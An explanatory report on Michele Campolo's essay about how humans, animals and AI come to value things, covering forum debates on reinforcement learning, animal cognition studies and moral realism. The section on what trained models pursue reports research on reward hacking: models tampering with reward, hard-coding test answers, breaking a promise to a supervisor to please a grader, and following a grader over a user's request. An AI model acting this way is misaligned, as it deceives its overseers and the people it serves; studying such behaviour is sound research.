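# Michele Campolo's "On value in humans, other animals, and AI"

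## The January 2023 post and its account of value

"On value in humans, other animals, and AI" is a short essay about how people come to find things valuable, how other animals differ in this, and what an AI would need in order to find things valuable as people do. Michele Campolo published it on 31 January 2023 on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where researchers post work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as intended or as they should.

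Campolo begins by observing that most people see a huge and obvious difference between increasing the world's happiness and increasing its suffering, but little difference in value between collecting coins and collecting stamps. A machine could pursue any of these goals without recognizing the first difference, and Campolo would like AI to find it as obvious as people do. Campolo thinks an idea of how value works in people is a good place to start, though copying the human mind exactly is probably not the best approach.

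### The project behind the post

Campolo has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and was then working with funding from CEEALAR, a centre in Blackpool, England, that houses people doing research connected with effective altruism. In a forum profile, Campolo explains the motive for the work by asking how someone in the year 1500, given the technology, would build an AI that can tell people witch hunts are a terrible idea, and convincingly explain why, when many people around its maker think the opposite. An AI that simply obeyed, or that took its values from the people it observed, would presumably go along with the hunts. Campolo therefore wants to build a philosopher AI that works out ethics on its own and then communicates its beliefs, as described in the introduction to the series of posts, *Ongoing project on moral AI*. There, Campolo prefers "moral" as a target to "safe" or "aligned".

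Three earlier posts led up to this one. In April 2021 Campolo wrote about naturalism, here the claim that people can learn what is right or wrong by observing the physical world, much as they learn scientific facts. Naturalism is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Campolo argued that if naturalism is correct, there is a possible agent that starts with a drive for knowledge, learns moral facts and then acts on them. One reader objected that plenty of humans know what is moral and disregard it. Campolo replied that the claim was only that such an agent is possible, not that every agent would behave this way. In November 2021 Campolo went further and conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world, expressed in ordinary language, could become aligned just by reasoning, without feelings, empathy or social drives.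 If the conjecture was wrong, Campolo expected the AI to conclude that nothing is valuable.

The third post, *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment*, from August 2022, gave a reason to prefer this route. Research on controlling AI also helps people with bad aims control it, whereas an AI that forms its own values by thinking critically would be less useful to them. The obvious objection is that such people would build an obedient AI and ignore the moral one. Campolo agreed that bad actors would not care what a morally reasoning AI thought, but defended the weaker claim that work on moral reasoning helps them less than work on control does. This argument is much less persuasive for readers who think uncontrolled AI is likely to shape the future, which Campolo thought unlikely.

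### From sensation to values

The 2023 post leaves that argument aside and describes how the human case works, starting from sensation. The senses carry information from the body and its surroundings into the mind. After some processing, and given enough experience of the right kind, a person perceives a world made of objects. A rock stands out from its surroundings because of its edges, colour and weight, and because a body can move through air but not through rock.

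The mind can then combine these objects. Someone who has seen various rocks in different places can imagine them all lying together, even if they have never seen them that way. People also apply general skills such as categorisation, abstraction and induction to what is in their minds. Campolo calls all of this "mental content", which includes perceptions, sensations, imagined scenes and ideas. Because people can combine mental content in so many ways, they arrive at ideas that don't correspond to any single perceivable object. Campolo's examples are mathematics, religion and ethics. The first of the post's three key points is that mental content in humans can be abstract.

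The second key point is that some mental content drives behaviour. A person who feels very hungry will usually do something about it. This need not be entirely conscious, since someone can reach for a glass of water without attending to the sensation or realising that it is thirst. Campolo uses "drives" narrowly, for content that changes what a person is trying to do. Strong hunger does this, and for a while it can override other aims. Seeing an obstacle may change how a person carries out a plan, but it is unlikely to change what the plan is for.

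Campolo then splits the content that drives behaviour into roughly two groups. The first is innate drives such as hunger and thirst, which work similarly in other animals and stay mostly fixed. Short of drastic changes to body or mind, a person will feel hunger and act on it nearly every day of their life. The second is whatever a person recognises as valuable, worth doing, better than the alternatives, or simply good. The post has no short name for this second group, so this report calls its contents "revisable drives". The important thing about these drives is that they can change as people live and reflect, which is the post's third key point.

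The post illustrates this with examples and reports no experiments. A philosopher adjusts her beliefs about value as she learns and thinks more about ethics, and then acts on her new views. A former believer no longer values prayer, having decided that the idea of a god doesn't fit with the rest of his knowledge. Someone works out what seems worth buying, writes a shopping list, and buys the items.

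The philosopher changes her mind about what matters, while the former believer stops valuing prayer because he changes his mind about what exists. The shopper may not have changed any value, since a sceptic could say that writing the list is only a way to work out how to satisfy hunger and other existing wants. Campolo includes this example to show that deliberation guides action in ordinary life as well as in ethics, and it does show that. It also makes the category of revisable drives very wide, which matters when the comparison turns to animals.

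Campolo then answers the opening question. People often experience pleasure and pain, and from these experiences they learn to classify many things as good or bad for themselves. Then, "through a mix of empathy, generalisation, and reflection", they reach the idea of what is good or bad for others. This idea comes up so often that the difference between spreading happiness and spreading suffering seems evident to them and affects what they do, "hopefully" in the right direction. Campolo doesn't separately explain why collecting coins and collecting stamps seem alike. Presumably it is because neither hobby has much more to do with anyone's pleasure or pain than the other.

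The post does not specify how much empathy, generalisation and reflection each contribute, though Campolo's November 2021 list of the causes of altruism helps a little. It describes empathy as a positive or negative response to what somebody else is feeling. Such a response would make another person's pain unpleasant to witness, but it would not by itself produce a general idea that covers strangers one never meets. That idea more likely comes from generalisation and reflection. The 2021 conjecture treated empathy and subjective experience as unnecessary for an AI, while the 2023 account gives both a part in how humans reach the idea. The two positions are compatible, since a machine might reach the same idea another way, but the human case is then weaker evidence that reasoning alone would be enough.

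The post gives an account of how people come to have the concept of good for others. Its readers raised the question of whether that concept corresponds to any moral fact. The post does not use the word "valence", psychologists' term for how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Campolo introduced the term later, in the comments, and did not build an argument on it until 2025.

### How far other animals differ

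Campolo claims that other animals have more constrained mental content than humans. They are more tied to what they perceive at the moment and worse at combining mental objects. They probably understand that pond water quenches thirst as well as river water. But while a dog's owner is an object in the dog's mind, many of the owner's beliefs are not. Campolo writes that some animals can attribute simple intentions and perceptions to others but seem to have trouble with more complex beliefs. Campolo also claims that other animals' behavior stays closer to perception and can be explained well without appealing to reflection or any abstract idea of value.

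The belief question bears on value because Campolo's 2021 list also included theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and feel. Without it, people probably could not reason about what is good for anyone else. The standard test of theory of mind uses false beliefs. If a man wrongly thinks an object is in one place, an observer who tracks his beliefs will expect him to look there, even if the observer knows the object is gone. Kano and colleagues (2019) recount in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* that the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had argued that chimpanzees have a theory of mind but probably do not understand false beliefs. Campolo's remark is close to that older view, which experiments had begun to cast doubt on more than six years before the post.

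Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed short films to 41 captive apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans) and recorded their eye movements. In one film, a figure in a King Kong suit hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The man leaves through a door, the figure runs off, and the man returns with a stick and walks up the middle between the haystacks. Both are now empty, so an ape that looks first at the haystack where the man last saw the figure is not looking at the figure's real location. In a second film, the man searches for a stolen stone under two boxes. Twelve people who saw only the man's approach or reach could not guess which side he would choose, so his movements probably did not reveal it.

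Across the two films, the apes looked first at the place the man had in mind more often than at the other. The effect is modest. The haystack film alone produced only a trend, and when the team repeated it with the same apes, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The result was significant only when the two runs were combined (p = 0.039). However, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, found supporting evidence by measuring how apes helped a person instead of where they looked. As a group, the apes passed a nonverbal test that one-year-old children pass.

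This does not extend to animals in general. Macaques do not seem to reason about false beliefs, according to *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025). Campolo's example, the dog, also holds up fairly well. *Investigating belief understanding in children* (2023) gave 32 children aged five and six a task that an earlier study had given to pet dogs. The experimenters moved a reward, and then an adult pointed out the wrong container. When the adult had not seen the move and was honestly mistaken, the children tended to find the reward anyway. The dogs followed the bad advice more often when the adult had not seen the move than when the adult had. So the dogs were sensitive to something about what the adult had seen, but most of them did not use it as the children did.

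On the first key point, the divide looks more gradual than the post suggests. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, review a wider body of work and reach the same view, without claiming that apes match people. They note, for example, that chimpanzees and bonobos give alarm calls more readily when their companions do not yet know about the threat. This does not settle whether such abilities contribute to values. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) accepts that there is evidence of belief attribution in some primates, but adds that nobody knows whether the ability plays any part when animals learn norms.

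Research published since 2023 further challenges the claim about reflection. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. They ran five experiments with 15 to 23 animals in each. In the first two, a chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one container, made a choice, got a clue favouring another container, and chose again. The order of the stronger and weaker clues varied, and the animals switched far more often when the weaker clue came first. The abstract of a later talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives the figures for 15 chimpanzees. In both experiments, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

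That much could come from simply following the best clue in sight, and Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass. The later experiments are harder to explain in this way:

- In the third, the chimpanzees heard food rattle in one container, saw food in a second and got no clue about a third. When the experimenter took the second away, they mostly chose the one that had rattled, so they had kept the weaker evidence in mind.
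- In the fourth, hearing the same rattle again did little to change their choices, while a new kind of clue, such as a second piece of food dropping into the box, did.
- In the fifth, the experimenter undermined the first clue without offering a new one for the alternative. A stone came out of the box that had rattled, or a picture of an apple turned out to be what the animal had seen through blurry glass. The chimpanzees switched more often than when the experimenter revealed something harmless, such as a leaf.

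Engelmann put the overall rate at about 80 per cent of choices and said about 18 of 20 animals followed the expected pattern. He told 404 Media, in *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, that nobody had really believed the animals would manage the fifth experiment.

An earlier study by O'Madagain and colleagues, described in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), had pointed in this direction. Apes and children chose the larger of two rewards, then the boxes were turned to show the rewards through lenses that altered their apparent size. Apes and five-year-olds responded to the conflict by peeking in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages checked again, while chimpanzees ignored the partner. Chimpanzees did heed another's choice in a case described in the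 2026 talk. They changed their minds more when they had no evidence and could see that a competitor had some than when the positions were reversed, though this result only just reached significance (p = 0.043).

It is unclear how widespread such abilities are. *Nonverbal Rationality* (2025) tested how dogs, pigs and two-year-old children responded to informants who were either reliable or right only half the time. None adjusted selectively to the unreliable informants. Since the children failed too, failing such a test does not by itself distinguish an animal from humans.

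Engelmann's interpretation contradicts Campolo's second claim. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he says the chimpanzees' behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees, but leaves open what form reflection takes in a mind without language. If they are right, the post's claim that animal behaviour can be explained well without reflection is too strong for chimpanzees.

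The third key point still holds, because it concerns what an agent acts for. In all of these experiments the chimpanzee wants the food throughout, and only its belief about where the food is changes. Under Campolo's distinction, that belief is like the obstacle in the path, because it alters how the animal pursues its aim but not the aim itself. No chimpanzee in these studies came to think that food mattered less than it had supposed, as the former believer did with prayer. The findings do narrow the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because they show that chimpanzees have some of the abilities that revising a value would require. They can hold a belief, notice that its support has gone and drop it.

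The shopping list example complicates this. If working out what to buy and then buying it counts as a revisable drive, then working out which box to open and then opening it seems to count too. Campolo could exclude the chimpanzees by requiring that reflection change the end as well as the means, but that would probably exclude the shopping list too. The philosopher and the former believer are better examples, and nothing in the animal evidence yet resembles them.

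### The claim about AI

Campolo applied the same test to machines. In January 2023 the post described the third key point as a critical difference between humans and the AI systems of that time. Those systems were getting better at learning, so in a sense experience did change their behaviour. But designers, programmers or users still chose their tasks, and no system chose its own through a process of reflection. Take reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a numerical signal, the reward, makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. The system finds new ways of earning the reward, and somebody else has decided what earns it. (An appendix to the post argues that reinforcement learning by itself is a poor model of people. It also defends describing such systems as reward maximisers, and that is the part a reader disputed.)

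This did not surprise Campolo, since in a sense people want AIs to do what people want. Campolo nevertheless proposed connecting action to reflection in AI, and predicted that with enough research and experiments this would produce systems that think critically about values and see the world much as humans do. The post contains no design for such a system, but Campolo promised a later post with ideas for how to write the algorithm.

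## Objections in 2023 about reward and moral facts

The post drew 16 comments on the Alignment Forum, nearly all of them part of two arguments. One was about reward and started from an appendix in which Campolo compares the post's account of value with shard theory. The other was about whether there are any moral facts for a reflecting AI to find.

### Whether people are reinforcement learners

Daniel Filan introduced the researcher Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP in 2023 and described shard theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. Campolo discusses one essay from this line of work, Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), in the appendix.

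Turner argued that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, whereas many people expected that a smart enough system trained by reinforcement learning would come to want reward. When a person bites into a pizza, the brain releases reward, which makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts were about friends, the shop nearby and how to pay, and few were about reward, so the person comes to care more about pizza and friends than about reward. In the same way, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of finding and moving trash. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

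Turner thinks people learn by reinforcement in this way. Campolo agrees that people are not simple reward maximisers, but concludes that it is a mistake to model them as reinforcement learning agents. Campolo thinks it is accurate enough to say that those agents maximise reward, and considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, a good abstraction of many reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its own reward signal, but denies that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

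Turner and Campolo explain differently why people don't "wirehead", which means stimulating one's own reward system directly instead of pursuing anything else. Turner says that past rewards have taught people to care about particular things, such as dogs, and that people can foresee they would stop caring about these things if they wireheaded. Campolo says that what a person considers worth doing competes with their other drives when they choose how to act.

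In both explanations, a person's values can outweigh the pull of reward, but the two differ on where values come from. Turner thinks past reinforcement produces them, while Campolo thinks a person can also gain or lose a value by reflecting. The former believer who gives up prayer is an awkward case for Turner, because prayer may have been rewarding until the day he stopped. Turner could reply that reinforcement also built the habit of dropping ideas that don't fit together. That may be true, but if every act of reflection counts as the product of earlier reward, it is hard to say what human behaviour would count against the theory. Campolo's explanation has a gap too, because it doesn't include what decides the outcome when values compete with other drives, and in an addict the values often lose.

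### The convergence theorems

Campolo had defended the usual description of reinforcement learning by mentioning convergence theorems, which show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm ends up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. A commenter, apparently Turner, asked for an example of such a theorem applying to PPO, a widely used algorithm, on an interesting task. Campolo was not familiar with PPO and instead appealed to practice, arguing that people put reward in place A because they want an agent that goes to A, and that nobody would use these methods if agents usually ended up far from A.

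The commenter then listed conditions that real agents can't meet. Q-learning, a standard textbook algorithm, shows what these are. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The factor γ discounts later reward, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The estimates are guaranteed to become correct only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times and the learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that they add up to infinity.

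An agent in the physical world that tried everything would soon die, and a language model will never produce every possible sequence of words even once. The commenter added that an AI able to change itself could set its own learning rate to zero, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. Turner's essay makes the same point about people. If the theorems applied to them, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

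The commenter is right about the theorems. Campolo supposed that the conditions fail, and asked whether it was still misleading to say that an agent which reliably goes to A is maximising reward. The commenter replied that the phrase is harmless as a description of what the agent did in training, but encourages people to assume that the agent cares about reward and will pursue it elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been there. Saying that it maximised reward would have accurately summarised its training, but would have been a bad guide to what it would do if someone moved the coin.

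### What trained models pursue

Turner's 2022 argument relied partly on the claim that a system would learn to care about things like trash before it had a concept of reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By 2025 Turner had withdrawn this claim for language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake, and cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

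Turner also separated this from what people usually call reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. A model can do well at a task in this unintended way without caring about reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit flaws in four test games without being told to. One of the four games involved tampering with reward, so not all of the exploits were of the kind Turner's distinction marks as harmless. But a model that exploits a flaw may have learned only that trick.

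Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the motive more directly. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might take that as a clue to what everyone else wants.

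Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest when it thought honesty would score well.

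The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

These results count against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive, and they make Campolo's way of talking about reinforcement learning look more reasonable. They don't support the convergence theorems. They also fit Turner's account of how reward works, since if a model already thinks about graders, reward will strengthen those thoughts whenever they help it score well.

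Turner said in 2025 that a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself would prove the prediction wrong. The results don't show such a system. In the promise test, breaking the promise both pleases the grader and completes the task. The closest example of choosing reward over the task is a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, in which a user asked for an odd number, stray text showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and that the trend comes from a single training run. The results also don't show whether people are reinforcement learners, the point on which Campolo and Turner disagree most.

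### Whether "worth doing" means anything

The second argument began when a commenter said that nobody was trying to build an AI that reflects on its values because most people in the field are not moral realists. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay by a critic of that consensus, gives a similar picture of LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum. The commenter predicted that an AI asking itself what is worth doing would decide that the question makes no sense and replace it with something like "what do I want to do?"

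Campolo expected the AI to be uncertain about morality instead, and perhaps also about what morality is. Its conclusions would depend on its learning algorithm, training environment and initial biases. This is a large concession for someone who hopes an AI can work out ethics on its own. If two AIs reason carefully but reach different conclusions because their training differed, then on a realist view at least one of them is wrong, and more reasoning may not reveal which.

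Asked directly, Campolo would "definitely choose realism" over anti-realism if those were the only two labels. Campolo claimed no special access to moral facts, and reported reasoning about ethics with much the same skills as about anything else. The commenter asked what information the word "good" carries. Two people who disagree about whether there is a dog in the house share a world in which certain patterns of matter affect their senses, and they can go and look. The commenter saw no similar explanation of how moral reflection works.

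Campolo answered that the story works about as well with "good" or "bad" in place of "dog", and pointed to valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. Researchers may one day be able to tell from a person's brain state whether they feel good or bad. Campolo added that very few moral philosophers favour maximising bad feelings for as many beings as possible, but gave this agreement little weight, since many people once thought slavery was acceptable.

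The commenter's argument rested on the mechanism that brings people to agree about dogs, not on the agreement itself, because the same mechanism makes their beliefs about dogs correct. The commenter accepted that emotions are brain states that others can check, but held that a person's caring about them is just a fact about that person's brain, and could not see what argument would show that caring is correct. A brain scan could show that someone is in pain, but Campolo and the commenter already agreed that pain exists.

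### From "bad for someone" to "bad"

Campolo responded with what the comment calls a toy example, in four steps:

1. X is a mental state that feels bad to anyone who has it.
2. X, when many minds experience it on a large scale, is bad.
3. Causing X on a large scale is bad.
4. When deciding what to do, I will discard actions that cause X and choose others.

Campolo expected some people to see gaps in the reasoning between the steps, and proposed a test for anyone who rejects the move from the first to the second. The test is to keep the first step but change "bad" to "good" in the second, so that a state which feels bad to everyone who has it is good when many have it. This version seems less reasonable than the original to many reflecting minds, and Campolo wants an AI that also recognizes the difference.

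The commenter thought the argument depended on the word "bad". Children learn to use it for things that hurt, things they want to avoid and things that make their parents angry, and on this view the word still mostly refers to those things. The argument then runs from "each person wants to avoid their own suffering" to "suffering is to be avoided" to "my parents will punish me for causing it", which the commenter found no more logical than its opposite. Campolo replied that for many adults "bad" no longer overlaps much with what their parents forbid, which is probably why the last step looks weak. This answers the point about parents but not the broader suggestion that adults, too, call things bad because they have learned to avoid them. The exchange ended soon afterwards, when Campolo asked what the commenter was after and the commenter said it was mostly to change Campolo's mind.

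The swap test shows that people don't treat the two conclusions as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the original conclusion follows. Losing at chess feels bad to the loser. "So losing, on a large scale, is bad" sounds better than "so losing, on a large scale, is good", but neither follows, because every loss is somebody else's win. The test also omits the sceptic's preferred replacement, "bad for the many minds that experience it". That conclusion follows more securely from the first step than Campolo's does, and it gives nobody else a reason to act.

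Another difficulty for Campolo's aims is that the test relies on what seems reasonable to many reflecting minds, and in 1500 many such minds would have found the case for witch hunts reasonable. An AI trained to share people's sense of which steps are sensible could also inherit their errors.

Thomas Nagel defends the disputed step in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argues that a person in severe pain not only dislikes it but sees a reason for it to stop, and that this reason does not seem to depend on whose pain it is. He imagines two patients in a burn ward who both want morphine. If pain gave a reason only to the person feeling it, each could understand why the other wanted the drug, but neither would have any reason to want the other to get it. Nagel finds that attitude very hard to accept. His argument helps with the chess example, because a loss in chess is bad for one player and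 good for the other, whereas one person's pain usually benefits nobody. However, Nagel admits that he finds the claim self-evident, which makes it hard for him to argue for it. Someone could believe that only their own pain gives them a reason to want it to stop without contradicting themselves.

Sharon Street challenges the feeling of self-evidence itself in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value, and asks how that influence relates to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have pushed people towards the truth. If there is one, realists must say that seeing moral truths helped human ancestors survive. Street thinks it is a better biological explanation that certain values led to behaviour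 that left more offspring, whether or not those values were true. The commenter's story about parents and punishment has the same form, with childhood in place of evolution.

Pain looks like an exception, since its badness seems to lie in the feeling. Street replies that if pain is by definition a feeling that a creature takes as a reason to make it stop, then its badness depends on the creature's attitude, which is what anti-realists say about value. If pain is only a sensation, she argues, evolution explains why creatures came to be against it, and the dilemma applies to pain too.

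Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering two cases. If pain usually is bad, then evolution happened to give creatures a true starting belief by making them think so, and the realist can accept this link between evolution and moral truth. If pain usually is not bad, then people's moral beliefs are probably mistaken, and the realist should accept that. Either way, evolution adds nothing to the doubts people could already have had about whether pain is bad. Skarsaune also thinks Street defines realism too strictly, because realists such as Nagel need value to be independent of what people believe about it, but not of the immediate reactions that make a sensation painful.

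Skarsaune's reply defends Campolo's second step against one objection but gives no reason to believe that step, because the first case assumes that pain is bad. Street's position also makes the commenter's prediction less likely. Street is an anti-realist who thinks that there are truths about value, which depend on the attitudes of those who value things. An AI that came to agree with Street would answer "what is worth doing?" from whatever attitudes its training had given it, rather than dismiss the question as meaningless.

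## The 2023 agent design and the 2025 argument from conscious experience

In December 2023 Campolo published "Free agents", which presents the ideas promised in the January post for an AI that reflects on its values. A free agent starts with values its designer chose and revises them by its own reasoning. The freedom is freedom of thought, so even a chatbot that can only answer yes or no could be a free agent.

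### The free agent design

The agent builds a graph that models the world. Each point is a state, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. An evaluation gives every state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer sets the initial numbers, much as evolution made some experiences feel good and others feel bad to people.

The agent also has a workspace, which Campolo compares to the mental sketchpad where a person replays a tune or adds two numbers. It learns by trial and error how to copy information into the workspace, change it and store the result. These steps help it reach valuable states and can also lead it to change the numerical values of those states. Human consciousness inspired the workspace, but Campolo said in a comment that an AI could have one without being conscious.

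The design doesn't explain why a conclusion about value would change the numbers. Campolo suggests either assuming that it does or adding a mechanism that detects when actions conflict with beliefs about value and overwrites the habit responsible. In the post's example, programmers give a robot the belief that yellow is the most important colour, and the mechanism eventually makes it choose yellow shoes over red ones. The mechanism would work equally well for any belief about value, so the agent's behaviour would depend heavily on which beliefs it forms.

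A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thought the starting values were central to that. The commenter doubted that a society made up entirely of capable sociopaths would make moral progress, and recalled stories in which attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others only made them better at manipulating people. Campolo expected agents with different starting values to converge to some extent, but did not know how much and wanted to find out by experiment. Another commenter replied that humans had already run this experiment on themselves, and that they often arrive at the golden rule but also go to war over small disagreements.

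In 2025 Campolo added a note to the post expressing some dissatisfaction with the toy model, which describes a free agent from the outside and leaves many details open.

### The 2025 argument

In August 2025 Campolo gave a reason to expect convergence, at least among conscious beings, in a post titled "With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally". The more formal version of the claim is that for any conscious agent there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. Campolo calls the argument speculative and gives working definitions of its terms:

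- A **conscious agent** has experiences, some of which feel good or bad. It can roughly tell what it does from what happens to it, and what it knows affects how it acts.
- **Knowledge** is whatever results from experience and from reasoning about experience. It includes skills and knowing what pain feels like, so nobody could get all of it from books.
- An agent **acts rationally** if it can roughly tell reliable ways of acquiring knowledge from unreliable ones, and does X instead of Y when it has reliably learned that X is better.
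- An agent **acts morally** if it takes other beings' experiences into account, puts good experiences ahead of bad ones, and is fairly impartial about whose they are. It must also do this because its own reasoning tells it that this matters.

The moral standard is low, mostly ruling out what nearly everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing many people for fun. The requirement about the agent's own reasoning excludes a four-year-old who behaves well only because her parents get upset when she misbehaves.

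Campolo describes an agent that starts with only reflexes and feelings that strengthen some habits and weaken others. True beliefs usually help it get what feels good, so it learns to form beliefs reliably and to act on them. It then notices how feelings affect its behaviour, and that extreme suffering seizes its attention and seems to call for action. It also learns that other beings can feel the same way. Campolo argues that from then on, suffering and happiness seem to matter more than other things, no matter who feels them, and the agent chooses accordingly.

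The early steps are fairly modest. The chimpanzees that dropped a belief once it lost its support had already learned to do something like this, and they did it for food. The last step is much harder to accept. It resembles the move from "bad for someone" to "bad" that Campolo defended in the 2023 comments, but Campolo now predicts that agents will make this move, whether or not it is valid.

### The two buttons

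Campolo supports the last step with a thought experiment. A person learns they will soon suffer a great deal unless they push a button. They can think for as long as they like, without fear or anxiety, and they know they wouldn't later consider the suffering worthwhile. In the second version, a stranger will suffer instead. The person will never feel guilt, empathy or any other effect of the decision. Campolo hopes readers will push the button both times.

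The person is not suffering while making either decision. Campolo concludes that reasoning leads to both choices in much the same way, and that a rational machine could in theory reason like this. Campolo accepts that the thought experiment proves nothing, but thinks it suggests the judgement doesn't rely on a uniquely human emotion.

The readers who answer are all human, though, and can't switch off their empathy for the sake of a story. According to Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, people usually make such choices by imagining the possible outcomes, responding to each with feeling, and choosing the one that feels best overall. A reader who imagines a stranger in agony may feel bad while deciding and push the button for that reason, even though the story removes the feelings that would follow the decision.

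Pushing the second button also requires no sacrifice. Even a very slight preference for a stranger's welfare would be enough reason to push it, so doing so shows at most that other people's suffering matters to some degree. Campolo's conclusion is far stronger, that the agent would put moral action ahead of everything else. A better test would require a large sacrifice to push the button, and many people who would otherwise push it might then hesitate.

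### Whether knowledge of suffering moves an agent

Whether an agent could know that a stranger is suffering and not care depends partly on what valence is. Carruthers compares two theories. On the first, valence is a command about the experience it belongs to, such as "less of this!". On the second, valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. Pain, for example, represents how bad damage to the body is.

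Carruthers prefers the second theory, that valence marks things as good or bad. If negative valence were a command to have less of an experience, it should make people look away from a gruesome accident, yet they find it hard not to look. The second theory can explain this, because bad things are worth knowing about. Brain researchers also find valence mainly outside the areas that plan actions, and a command would probably appear in those areas.

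The command theory would be a problem for Campolo's argument because a stranger's pain would contain a command to reduce that pain, but only the stranger would receive it. Carruthers adds that if valence also drives all decisions, as some believe, every decision aims at getting certain experiences for oneself.

The value theory suits the argument better, because it lets feelings be about things in the world. An agent could then care about a stranger's injury without aiming at any experience of its own. But the theory concerns value for the organism that has the feeling, so it doesn't make anyone impartial. On this theory, valence also motivates only indirectly, by feeding into decisions or attracting attention. Carruthers notes that animals and people can enjoy something without being motivated to pursue it. Knowing how good or bad something feels is even less directly connected to action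 than feeling it.

This difficulty lies in the word "better" in Campolo's definition of rational action. An agent that learns an action is better for itself has an obvious motive to do it. But if the action is better for a stranger, the definition makes the agent act only if "better" no longer means better for the agent. Being moved by other people's good would then be part of what "rational" means, and the earlier argument that rationality benefits agents would no longer show that they become rational. Almost any agent benefits from true beliefs about where food is, but often not from a policy of helping strangers to its own detriment.

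### The reply to nihilism

Campolo also considers agents that conclude that nothing matters. The reply is that a rational agent would admit that it might be wrong, and this small doubt would be enough to guide it. Suppose an agent's confidence in nihilism is p, and it gives the rest to the view that suffering matters. If pushing the button is better by an amount V on that view, the overall advantage of pushing is:

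p × 0 + (1 − p) × V

This is positive whenever p is less than 1. For an agent that is 99 per cent sure that nothing matters, pushing still has an expected value of V/100, and the agent has no reason not to push.

Campolo credits a similar idea to the philosopher Michael Huemer, but warns that Huemer might not agree with the comparison. In *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism* (2013), Huemer starts from the principle that if knowing a claim is true would give someone a reason to act, and knowing it is false would give them no reason against acting, then any reason to believe the claim is some reason to act. For example, a man who likes to fire his gun at random in the woods has a reason to stop if there is any chance of hitting someone. Huemer argues that, in the same way, even people who doubt moral realism have some reason not to torture babies, because it might be objectively wrong. He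 concludes that this reason is itself an objective moral reason, and so moral realism is true.

Francén (2024), in *A Failed Proof of Moral Realism*, finds the argument about torture fairly convincing but rejects that final conclusion. Huemer's principle has to cover moral reasons, and an anti-realist can accept it as true only relative to the standards of a person or community. Huemer's proof therefore assumes what it is meant to show.

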